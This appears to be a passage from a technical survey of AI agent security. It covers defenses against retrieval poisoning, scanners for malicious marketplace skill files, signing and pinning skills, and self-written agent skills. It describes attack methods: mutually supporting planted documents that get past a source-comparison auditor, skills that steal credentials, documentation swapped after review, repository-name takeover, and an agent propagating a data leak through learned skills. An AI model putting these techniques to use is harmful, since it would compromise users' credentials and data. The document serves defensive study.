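An origin label has to cover the chunks, summaries, graph descriptions and any other text that software generates from a document. If the web page with the false bank details enters the corpus, its account number may end up in the graph's description of the supplier, and blocking the page's chunks would not remove it from there. Bounded Provisional Visibility would have the same gap if a firm used it with such a graph, because hiding an expired document would not hide descriptions already generated from it.

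Under the least-trusted rule, one doubtful page that mentions the supplier would make the graph's whole description of that supplier untrusted. The software could avoid this by keeping separate descriptions for trusted and untrusted sources, but this would make the index larger.

The system also has to enforce the label. A thesis by He cites an experiment by J. Liang and colleagues in which credibility labels on corpus entries cut the success rate of a graph attack from 89.2% to 45.7%. Attacks still succeeded because the model could read the labelled text and treat it as true.

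### What cloud services record

Firms that rent a retrieval service get only a partial record of where its documents came from. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares May 2026 documentation from AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI. All four services can link answers to retrieved sources. AWS, for instance, returns each document's address with the retrieved text. None provides cryptographic provenance for the corpus, so the records are not tamper-evident. The model also generates the citations in its answers, and they can be wrong.

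Ansari considered 12 combinations of attacker role and skill, six of which applied to these records. The protection was partial against four of those six and inadequate against the other two. The comparison omits Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service on the grounds that it largely repackages OpenAI's product.

An address shows where a document came from but not whether its text has changed since the firm approved it. To detect changes, the firm would have to record the document's hash in its own manifest at approval and compare the stored file's hash with that record.

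### Checking figures against a registry

A manifest gives little protection against an employee who is authorised to approve or sign documents. Patil designed RAGShield for this case. It compares the figures in a new document with the same figures elsewhere.

1. Pattern-matching rules extract each amount or percentage along with what it describes, such as the standard tax deduction for a single filer, $15,000.
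2. The software looks up that item in a registry of figures from other sources.
3. If at least two other sources give the figure, the software calculates the share that agree with the new document. A share above 0.8 makes the figure "verified", zero makes it "suspicious", and anything between makes it "disputed".
4. If only one other source gives the figure, a disagreement also makes it "suspicious".

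If three sources give the deduction as $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, the share of sources that agree with it is 0/3 and the software blocks the passage. A calendar adds a second check, since US tax figures normally change on 1 January after an autumn announcement and a change at any other time raises an alarm. Suppliers don't change banks on a schedule, so the calendar wouldn't help with the false account number. Like the consistency check in MemPoison, the registry would flag genuine account changes as well as false ones.

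Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five US Internal Revenue Service publications. It caught all 430 altered figures, while a filter based on embeddings caught 79. The attacks were five variations on each of 86 figures, chosen because each figure appeared in at least two passages. The test therefore left out more than half of the registry's 199 distinct items, including those with no second passage to compare. Two passages from different sections of one publication also counted as separate sources, though an insider might be able to edit both.

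Detection fell to 69.1% when Patil simulated an attacker who knew how the system worked. The comparison caught every change to a figure that the rules had extracted, so all the misses were extraction failures.

The false positive rate is less well tested. Patil reports no false alarms on 100 harmless passages, but none of them contained government figures, so the registry check never ran. Honest documents that do contain such figures could well cause false alarms. In a small test, five of the 30 figures the rules extracted were extras, such as a total contribution limit alongside the basic one. The software could mistake a correct total for a wrong basic limit.

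The registry is also built from the corpus, so it may already contain poison. In a separate test, RAGShield detected 83% of attacks when up to a third of the registry was poisoned, 87.5% when half or two-thirds was, and 45.8% when all of it was. Detection rose in the middle range because conflicting sources triggered more alerts, and Patil notes that the system might then flag the correct figure instead of the false one.

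RAGShield also rejects documents without a valid signature, but Patil describes this layer only briefly and does not measure its contribution. Patil shows with a short proof, rather than an experiment, that an insider with a valid key can get an altered figure past a signature check. The paper is therefore weak support for claims about how well signed admission works in practice.

### Keeping raw text from the answering model

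Even after a poisoned document enters the corpus, a system can keep it from the model that writes the answer. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four components so that the answering model never reads a retrieved document.

The Extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short claims, each with its source. The Auditor compares the claims and rejects doubtful ones. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough for an answer, and the Synthesizer writes the answer from those claims alone. For each claim, the Auditor calculates

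risk = influence × (1 − support).

Influence measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. Support is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The Auditor rejects any claim whose risk exceeds 0.65.

On five question-answering datasets, attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time without a defence. The rate was 26.0% with TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages, 14.3% with RobustRAG, which combines answers from separate passages, and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. When there was no attack, Cordon-MAS refused 40% of questions and answered about 49% of all questions correctly. The undefended system answered about 53% correctly, so most of Cordon-MAS's refusals replaced wrong answers.

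Yu and colleagues attribute the protection to keeping raw text from the answering model, but their ablation suggests that comparing sources matters more. In support of their explanation, they found that telling an ordinary model to look for contradictions reduced attack success only from 34% to 24%, and that the model sometimes noticed a contradiction and repeated the false claim anyway. But when they removed the Auditor, attacks succeeded about 41% of the time on average, compared with 6% for the full system in the same test, even though the Synthesizer still saw no raw text.

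An attacker can exploit this by planting documents that agree with one another. Suppose one record gives the supplier's real account number, two planted notices give the same false one, and each claim has an influence of 0.8. Each false claim is supported by one of the two other documents, so its risk is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and it passes. The real number has no support, so its risk is 0.8 and the Auditor rejects it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, planted documents that supported one another got past the Auditor 70.3% of the time.

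## Scanning skill files from marketplaces

Cordon-MAS can keep raw documents away from the model that writes an answer, but an agent has to read a skill's instructions to use it. Suppose the firm installs a marketplace skill to help its purchasing agent process invoices. The agent loads SKILL.md as directions, and the skill's scripts run with the agent's permissions. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

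Skills are also harder to judge than memory entries. Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions where there should be only data, but a skill consists of instructions. Origin labels help less, since a rule against acting on untrusted content would make every stranger's skill useless. Operations that look dangerous are often legitimate. An invoice skill, for example, may need the password for the accounting system, a network connection and a command that installs a helper program. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) concludes that the deciding factor is usually whether the skill's advertised task justifies its actions. Processing invoices justifies reading the password, but not sending it to an unknown server.

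### The ClawHub campaign

In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload skills to ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw agents. SC Media reports that the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. According to The Hacker News, 335 of them belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as ordinary tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and video summarisers. Their professional-looking documentation included instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data.

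OpenClaw's creator responded with a reporting feature that hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. Users can report a skill only after finding it and recognising the problem, and four hostile accounts could hide a legitimate skill.

OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, would scan every skill published on ClawHub. The Hacker News describes the process.

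1. ClawHub computes a hash of the skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database.
2. If the database has no match, ClawHub uploads the skill for analysis by Code Insight, VirusTotal's model-based tool.
3. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious and blocks downloads if it is malicious.
4. ClawHub rescans all active skills every day, in case a clean skill has become malicious.

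The lookup matches only exact copies of known files, so the verdict on a new skill depends on Code Insight. A warning is weaker than quarantine because users can still install the skill. OpenClaw's maintainers said the scanning was "not a silver bullet" and could miss concealed prompt injections.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 on ClawHub, including some that posed as security scanners. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from 12% to about 8%. These changes are weak evidence of VirusTotal's effect because the marketplace had nearly quadrupled in size.

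### Kinds of scanner

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File lookup | Compares the skill's hash with those of known malware | Recognises only exact copies |
| Pattern rules | Search text and code for fixed patterns, such as a download command | Miss anything no rule describes and flag many normal installations |
| Code analysis | Traces data through scripts, for example from a password file to a network request | Doesn't cover instructions in ordinary language |
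| Model judge | A language model reads the skill and decides whether it is malicious | Costs more, and the skill's own text can mislead the model |
| Test run | Runs the skill in isolation and records what it does | Shows only what happens during the test |
| Combined reasoning | Links findings from text, settings and code before judging them | Depends on finding the relevant operations and connecting them correctly |

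*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner of the combined type. It uses rules and a language model to list a skill's sensitive operations, such as reading a password or sending data out. It then builds a graph that connects these operations through the data they share, compares the graph with known attack patterns, and has a language model judge it. In the paper's example, a scanner can detect the theft of credentials only by connecting three files: the instructions ask the agent to prepare a troubleshooting report, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to it, and a script sends it to an outside server.

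In a test on 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills, MalSkills had 92% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Removing the model that judges the graph raised the false positive rate to 49%. Removing the rules that find sensitive operations cut recall to 27%, but removing the fixed attack patterns changed nothing. On this benchmark, MalSkills therefore benefited from using rules to collect evidence and a model to interpret it. Replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered recall to 70% and raised the false positive rate to 14%.

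A small model may be enough if other software collects the evidence. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed analysis tools to find sensitive operations. A model that can run on the user's own computer infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need to do, then judges whether the operations fit that purpose. For example, network access would be normal for a skill that publishes software but unexpected for one that formats documents. This approach beat asking the same small models for a direct verdict in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark tested.

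### Twelve scanners on one benchmark

Guo and colleagues tested nine scanning tools in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills with a language model and checked each by running it in isolation. Another 703 came from ClawHub, and 27 came from the scanners' own test suites. The table shows six of the configurations, where "wild" means the 703 skills from ClawHub.

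| Scanner | Method | Recall, all | Recall, wild | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Rules and model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Rules and model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 15–23% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
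| VirusTotal | Many malware scanners | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

The wild figure for Sentry is a minimum calculated from its results on four kinds of attack, and the range for Cisco's rules comes from the reported drop in recall.

The scanners that use a model catch far more malicious skills but also flag roughly one in six to one in three harmless ones. VirusTotal has by far the lowest false positive rate, but the test favoured it because all 4,000 harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

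VirusTotal's recall on the wild skills also reflects what attackers uploaded. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 skills, and 609 of the 703 delivered malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those 609, but only 3 of the 33 skills that stole credentials directly. A marketplace that tested VirusTotal only on past ClawHub attacks would overestimate its protection against other kinds of attack.

Attacks written entirely as instructions were harder for most scanners to detect. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks carried by code but 74.8% of those carried by instructions. *MalSkillBench* claims in its abstract that even the strongest scanner collapses on instruction attacks, but in its detailed results Sentry caught 97.6% of them. The benchmark may make instruction attacks look easier to catch than they are, because it includes some that a model had already recognised. Guo and colleagues counted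 a generated instruction attack as valid if the test agent either followed it or recognised and refused it.

Tools built for ordinary software packages or for prompt injection did not work well on skill files. Some caught nearly every attack but also flagged almost every harmless skill, while others had few false positives but missed most attacks. Flagging a skill when either type of tool flagged it raised recall but combined the false positives of both.

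### A trained screen for SKILL.md

*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to score each SKILL.md file for maliciousness. A marketplace can then choose the score above which a person reviews the skill. On attack families absent from the training data, the model had 95.6% recall and a 3.3% false positive rate. Raising recall to 99% increased the false positive rate to about 23%. At 99% recall, the general-purpose language models in the same test flagged at least 87% of harmless skills, largely because they gave many skills the same score, which left few usable thresholds.

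SkillScreen performed worse on skills from unfamiliar collections. Its recall was 97.3%, but it flagged 36% of harmless skills at its normal threshold and about half when the threshold was low enough for 99% recall. One of these collections contained pairs of skills that differed only in their commands, such as one that reports free disk space and one that deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless versions along with all 90 malicious ones, so it was probably responding to the style of the text rather than to what the commands do. Huang and colleagues recommend training on harmless skills from more sources. SkillScreen could still miss harm found only in a skill's scripts, because it reads only SKILL.md.

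### Scans of whole marketplaces

Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 different skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and the team's own reviewers judged 400 of them malicious. Nine-tenths of those 400 stole data. The registries had not yet confirmed these findings when the paper appeared.

Three of the registries (ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory) said they already checked skills for security problems, but 262 of the 400 malicious skills came from them, so the checks evidently let some through. However, some of ClawHub's skills may predate the VirusTotal scans, because the team collected them partly from an archive.

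MalSkills raised far fewer false alarms in the seven registries than its benchmark result suggested. At the benchmark's 5% false positive rate, it would have flagged about 7,500 harmless skills, but it flagged only 220. One possible reason is that the popular skills in the benchmark perform more sensitive operations than a typical upload.

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces with a cheaper form of model judge. A small model reads the whole skill, and the software measures how much attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) each passage receives. A larger model then judges only the five passages that received the most attention. The idea is that an agent will follow a planted instruction only if the instruction draws its attention. Judging all the skills this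 way cost about $34, compared with an estimated $76 for the larger model to read them in full.

Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools and 27 as harmless, and could not agree on the other 121. The malicious purpose was obvious in 49 of the 131 and hidden behind an ordinary function in the other 82. One of those 82 was presented as a secure backup for credentials but uploaded the user's private keys.

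The 359 flags came from the attention method and the larger model reading whole skills. The attention method found 68 of the 82 hidden skills, and the larger model found 37. Etteib and colleagues report that 83% of flags were correct, but this excludes the security tools and the 121 disputed skills. If all the disputed skills were harmless, the figure would be 47%.

The scan probably missed many malicious skills as well. In a laboratory test with the threshold chosen to avoid false alarms, the method caught only 11 of 21.

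### Why estimates of prevalence differ

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills range from under 0.2% to about 12%, with a few higher. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) examined ClawHub for the security company Snyk within days of Koi's first audit and confirmed far fewer malicious skills than Koi had. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Yi Liu and others that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380.

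| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984 on ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |
| Yi Liu and others | 98,380 from public registries | 157 | 0.16% |
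| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 from three marketplaces | 131 | 0.10% |

Much of the difference comes from which marketplaces people scanned and when. Koi's first audit covered one small marketplace during a large campaign, ClawHavoc, which accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found. Wang and colleagues' results also vary by registry, with about 0.6% of skills from ClawHub being malicious, compared with 0.07% from Skills Directory.

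The studies also count different things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only skills they had confirmed by hand, and they did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. They found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, and their suspicious-download detector alone flagged 10.9%, which is close to Koi's figure. They also distinguish malicious skills from vulnerable ones, such as a skill that carelessly prints a password. Counting every skill with a security issue therefore gives a much higher number than counting only malicious ones. If Etteib and colleagues had counted the security tools and all the disputed cases as malicious, their share would have risen from 0.10% to 0.25%.

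Attackers upload the same skill many times, so counts of malicious skills depend on how duplicates are treated. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive while building their benchmark, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted a copy under another name or author separately. It makes sense to include copies when estimating a user's chance of coming across a malicious skill, but it is better to remove them when measuring how many different attacks a scanner must recognise.

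Ou and colleagues cite Cisco's statement that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. That implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, which is hard to reconcile with the more than 10,700 that Koi counted when it reported 824 malicious ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

As with memory entries, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when malicious skills are rare. As an illustration not based on any particular scanner, suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% are malicious, and its scanner has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

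- Of the 160 malicious skills, the scanner flags 152 and misses 8.
- Of the 99,840 harmless skills, it flags about 998.
- Of the 1,150 or so flags, 152 are right, which is about 13%.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 11.9% of skills were malicious, as in Koi's early figure, the same scanner's precision would be about 93%. A scanner that worked well during the ClawHavoc campaign could therefore produce mostly false alarms on a cleaner marketplace, even with the same error rates. This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks where half the skills are malicious. Sentry's scanner had a precision of about 80% in Guo and colleagues' test, but if only 0.16% of skills were malicious and its error rates stayed the same, fewer than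 1 in 100 of its flags would be right.

For half the flags to be right in the example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15%. MalSkills roughly matched that in its scan of the seven registries, where 65% of its flags were right, though its recall there is unknown. Huang and colleagues make the same calculation for SkillScreen at 99% recall and get a precision of 34% if 10% of skills are malicious and 4.5% if 1% are. They therefore recommend using it to choose skills for human review, not to block skills automatically. In the example marketplace, spending ten minutes reviewing each flagged skill would take about 190 hours.

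### What scanning leaves unchecked

A marketplace can't assume that a scanner's published recall will hold on its own skills. Cisco's scanner caught 96% of malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but only 10 of 65 in a sample that Etteib and colleagues had reviewed. They describe it as a pattern scanner, so they may have run it without its language model, and their sample consisted of skills that their own methods had flagged. A scanner can also give different results when rerun on the same skills. Wang and colleagues ran the published software from Yi Liu and others' study on the 57 of that study's 157 malicious skills they could still obtain, and it detected only 6.

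Blocking a skill only when several scanners flag it would reduce false alarms, but it would also let through attacks that only one of them detects. Blocking on any single flag would catch those attacks but raise more false alarms. Neither rule helps when the instructions and the code each look harmless and every scanner examines them separately. A scanner that analyses both together has a better chance of detecting the attack, provided it receives the whole folder. It still can't check instructions that the skill will download later, or changes that the publisher makes after the review.

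Scanners can also miss risks that arise from combinations of skills. Etteib and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines each skill in isolation, so it could pass a harmless-looking skill that tells the agent to install a malicious one. MalSkills, SkillLite and SkillScreen also examine one skill at a time. The purchasing firm might install one skill that reads supplier contracts and another that posts updates to a public website. Each could pass every scan, but an agent with both could publish the firm's prices if it followed instructions in a hostile document. To find that risk, the firm would have to check the combined permissions of its installed skills. A marketplace can't do this because it doesn't know what else the firm has installed.

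## Signing, pinning and re-checking skill files

A scanner examines a skill as it is on the day of the scan, but an agent may use the skill months later. In the meantime, the publisher can change the skill's files, or someone can change a web page that the agent reads when following the skill, and both kinds of change happened in 2026.

### Changes after review

According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company AIR built a test skill for designing web pages with Google's Stitch tool, got it accepted into a popular GitHub repository and advertised it on Instagram. The skill directed agents to follow the documentation at a web address AIR controlled. At first, the address led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill safe. AIR later replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only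 sent AIR the user's email address.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The evidence for the method is better. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the published file and found no malicious code in it. The file was still online three months after AIR's report. AIR also claims, according to SiliconANGLE, that more than 17,800 public add-ons take instructions from unverified outside sources. These add-ons are exposed to the same kind of change but aren't necessarily malicious.

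In the other case, attackers changed the skills themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes findings by the security company Zenity on Skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel. Attackers published copies of existing skills under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had gained enough downloads, the attackers added instructions to steal passwords and access keys.

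Zenity counted more than 1.7 million installs for one family of these skills. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* includes Zenity's caution that this figure counts downloads, not separate victims. The count also doesn't show how many people received a harmful version, because some may have installed an early copy and never updated it. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users had to delete installed copies themselves.

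### Keeping the approved version

Once the purchasing firm has reviewed its invoice skill, five measures would help ensure that the agent loads exactly the reviewed version. Most of them are familiar from ordinary software.

1. The firm records the skill's version number and a hash of the whole folder, and the agent's software loads the skill only if the hash still matches. Developers call this pinning.
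2. The firm or the marketplace keeps an unchangeable copy of that version. With only a hash, the firm could tell that the publisher had replaced the files but might be unable to get the approved ones back.
3. The publisher signs each release. A new version always has a new hash, so the old hash can't show who made the update, but a signature can.
4. A public log lists every release, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. A publisher who sees a release it did not make knows that someone else has used its key or account.
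5. The hosting site retires abandoned names, so that a stranger can't publish under a name that people already trust.

Pinning would have protected a firm that approved one of the copied skills on Skills.sh while it was still harmless. It would not have stopped AIR's test, because the skill's files stayed the same and only the documentation page that the agent fetched changed. ClawHub's daily rescans would also miss that change if they read only the files. The firm could save a copy of the page in the skill folder, review it with the other files and stop the agent from fetching the live version.

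Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version. The Hacker News recommends bringing in all new skills through one source the firm controls and re-checking them whenever anything changes.

### What marketplaces inherit from GitHub

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. One marketplace, ClawHub, distributes its own copies. The command-line tools of the other two, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, download skills from the skill authors' GitHub repositories, so what a user receives can change without any action by the marketplace. The team found that 21,800 listed skills were no longer in the repositories their listings pointed to.

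A listing can also come to point to a stranger's files. When a GitHub user changes their account name, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. If someone else registers the old account name and creates a repository with the old repository name, the address leads to the newcomer's files. GitHub retires the names of repositories once they have enough downloads, but the names of less popular repositories remain available.

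Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories open to this kind of takeover. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. The true number of affected skills may be higher, because the team had to register accounts by hand and so tested only repositories with at least five GitHub stars. The team kept the account names so that attackers couldn't use them, and advised the marketplaces to distribute their own copies of skills.

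Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* describes 23 plugins published under the official "openclaw" and "clawhub" prefixes but owned by unrelated accounts. ClawHub had not enforced ownership of the prefixes for every package already published. Skills.sh doesn't authenticate publishers. It lists a skill once someone has downloaded it with the Skills.sh tool while usage reporting is on.

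The study also tested whether a skill's repository helps to explain scanner alerts. For 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based analysis had flagged, it compared the skill with the documentation and code around it. Only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

This probably understates the risk. A case stayed on the list only if the repository looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in a reputable repository would drop out. AIR had placed its test skill in a repository with about 36,000 stars. Two reviewers judged all 18 repositories in a random sample benign, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% could still be malicious. At roughly one cent per skill, a marketplace could afford to repeat the comparison each time a skill changed.

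### A signed manifest

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes that an agent's software treat every skill as untrusted code until someone has verified its behaviour, even if it has a valid signature. Each skill has three parts,

skill = (manifest, content, signature).

The signature covers both the manifest and the content (SKILL.md and the scripts it refers to), so nobody can attach an approved manifest to different instructions. The manifest has five required fields.

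| Field | What it states | The invoice skill |
|---|---|---|
| Label | How sensitive the skill is and who may use it | Internal, finance department |
| Capabilities | The actions the skill may take, and on what | Read the invoice folder, contact the accounting system |
| Signer | The key that signed the skill | The firm's IT department |
| Version | A number that only rises | 3 |
| Verification | How far someone has checked the skill's behaviour | Declared |

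The runtime, the software that loads skills and carries out the agent's tool calls, makes seven checks before it reads any outside material. If any check fails, it does not load the skill.

1. The manifest contains every required field and no unknown ones.
2. The signer is on the operator's approved list.
3. The signature matches the manifest and content.
4. The label is within the signer's authority.
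5. The label is within the operator's own clearance.
6. The verification level is one that the signer may grant.
7. The runtime can register the declared capabilities with the gate that controls tool calls.

The runtime also rejects any version older than the newest one it has encountered, so an attacker can't bring back a release with a known flaw. But if version 4 of the invoice skill turned out to be malicious, the firm could not return to version 3 either. The signer would have to reissue the version 3 files as version 5.

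A skill's verification level determines which calls need a person's approval, with the aim of saving people's attention for unverified behaviour. For an "unverified" skill, the runtime asks a person to approve every irreversible action, such as sending an email. The signer of a "declared" skill has read it and vouches that it stays within its listed capabilities, so the runtime approves listed actions automatically. A "tested" skill has also passed a trial with agents that try to do damage. The highest level, "formal", requires a machine-checked proof, which Metere describes as aspirational.

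Metere gives two rules for actions that the manifest doesn't list. One denies them, while the other leaves irreversible ones to the operator's approval policy, which may require a person to decide. Denial is safer, because a hurried employee might approve an undeclared action.

### Comparing the log with what happened

Metere also proposes a test of whether the gate worked. After a run, the software makes two lists. One contains every change to a chosen set of files or other objects, and the other contains every irreversible action that the log records as approved and completed. The run passes only if

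changes found = actions logged,

with each entry matching in both the type of action and its target. A change with no log entry means that something bypassed the gate. An entry with no matching change means that the action failed silently or the log is false.

The comparison ignores what the agent wrote. If an employee approves an update to a supplier's record and the agent enters the fraudulent account number, the run passes because the action and target both match. Metere acknowledges this gap, and also that the test can't detect an agent that reads data and leaks it through a channel the log doesn't cover.

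Metere uses the same criterion to decide whether a skill counts as "tested". This is harder to justify, because an accurate log doesn't make a skill harmless. A skill that deleted every invoice would pass if the gate approved the deletions and logged each one.

In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison passed every clean run and caught every planted fault. The criterion catches all of these fault types by definition, so the result shows little more than that the code works. In another test, language models wrote 4,816 attacks, and Metere's open-source runtime blocked 76.3% of them without blocking any of 4,908 legitimate requests. Metere attributes the misses to attacks that the models had failed to make harmful, and reports 100% detection for the rest. But the excluded cases include requests with a harmless-looking action and target, whose content may still be harmful.

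### Declared permissions in SkillFortify

SkillFortify, a tool presented by Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, checks declared permissions before installation. It covers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the command line, with four levels of access: none, read, write and admin. From the commands, web addresses and code in a skill, the tool infers the level needed for each resource. It reports a violation if, for any resource,

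level inferred > level declared.

For example, if the invoice skill declares read access to the network but contains a command that uploads data, SkillFortify reports a violation.

Bhardwaj proves that if the tool reports no violation, running the skill never exceeds its declared permissions. The proof covers only operations that the tool can extract from the files. It excludes commands assembled while the skill runs, addresses read from another file, and anything the model does in response to ordinary-language instructions. AIR's skill depended on such instructions and an outside page, so a clean result would not have ruled out the later attack.

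The permissions are also coarser than Metere's, which name a particular server or folder. In SkillFortify, permission to upload invoices to the accounting system also covers uploading them to a thief's server. Bhardwaj notes that OpenClaw's marketplace doesn't require skills to declare their capabilities, so SkillFortify often has no declaration to check.

SkillFortify also gives each skill a trust score from four ratings between 0 and 1:

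score = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history.

A skill that scores below 0.25 is at level L0 ("unsigned"). L1 ("signed") starts at 0.25, L2 ("community verified") at 0.50, and L3 ("formally verified") at 0.75. These names can mislead. A new skill from an anonymous author, with no signature and no users, scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if its scan and history are clean, which makes it "community verified" although no community has reviewed it. Metere's levels avoid this because an authorised signer has to grant them, and good results on other checks can't make up for a missing one.

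The score also halves about every 69 days without an update, so a stable, pinned skill loses trust over time. A malicious update that the scan missed would reset the decay timer.

### Tests and adoption

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills. It detected 250 of the 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, which Bhardwaj had generated without malicious patterns. It did worse on attacks that depend on names. It detected four of eight skills with look-alike names and none of eight that imitated a private skill's name. The attackers in Zenity's case used look-alike names.

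SkillFortify pins skills with a lockfile that lists the exact version and hash of every skill and its dependencies. In ten test set-ups, the tool produced an identical lockfile when run twice. This shows that the process is repeatable, but Bhardwaj doesn't report a test with altered skills.

Adoption seems to be limited. Metere's runtime and SkillFortify are both open source, but neither paper reports a marketplace using them. SkillFortify does not yet sign skills or enforce permissions while they run. Sigstore already offers signing for open-source software, but no skill marketplace appears to require signatures or keep a public log of signed releases. Of the five measures, only hosting copies has a clear example in use, at ClawHub.

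### What signing leaves open

The attackers on Skills.sh could have validly signed their copied skills with their own keys. An attacker could also steal an honest publisher's key. Metere's design assumes that nobody has stolen the operator's signing key. A public log might reveal a release signed with a stolen key, but only if the publisher checks the log.

Signatures also don't cover instructions that the agent fetches while it works. A list of permitted servers would block an unexpected address, but the skill listed AIR's address as its documentation page from the start, so a reviewer would probably have approved it. Requiring the user's approval before running any downloaded script would have given them a chance to stop the attack.

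Declared permissions can't prevent harm that a skill does while staying within them. If the invoice skill has permission to pay suppliers, it can pay the wrong account without exceeding that permission. The publisher may have designed it to do this, or a legitimate skill may have used the false account number in the agent's memory.

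## Skills an agent writes from its own experience

A skill written by the firm's own agent has no outside publisher to sign it. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 30 invoices, and its software turns the records of those tasks into a new skill file for processing invoices. The file never passes through a marketplace scanner, and its recorded author is the firm's agent. But its contents still depend on what the agent did and read during those tasks, including any pages with false bank details.

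### From a record to an instruction

A self-improving agent records the request, the steps it took, the tool results and the outcome for each task. A language model reads a batch of these records, looks for steps that helped or were missing, and writes or edits a skill that the agent loads in later tasks. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on such systems and describes the check on a new skill as a selection step, because it determines what future agents will read.

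Systems differ in whose records they use and which of those records can change a skill. SkillClaw pools sessions from many users and sends each updated skill to all of them. Trace2Skill analyses successes and failures separately and then merges the lessons. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits each record into subtasks, judges what caused each outcome, and lets only successful, reusable discoveries change the skill library.

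In every case, the software turns a record of what the agent did into an instruction for future tasks. For example, a record that the agent once took an account number from an invoice might become the skill "take the account number from the invoice", which would apply to every payment and, in SkillClaw, reach every user. Often nobody approves the change. According to *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), existing systems check little more than whether a new skill duplicates an old one.

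*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether harm can pass from one task to another through skills alone. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings to an outside address and to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up the same leak.

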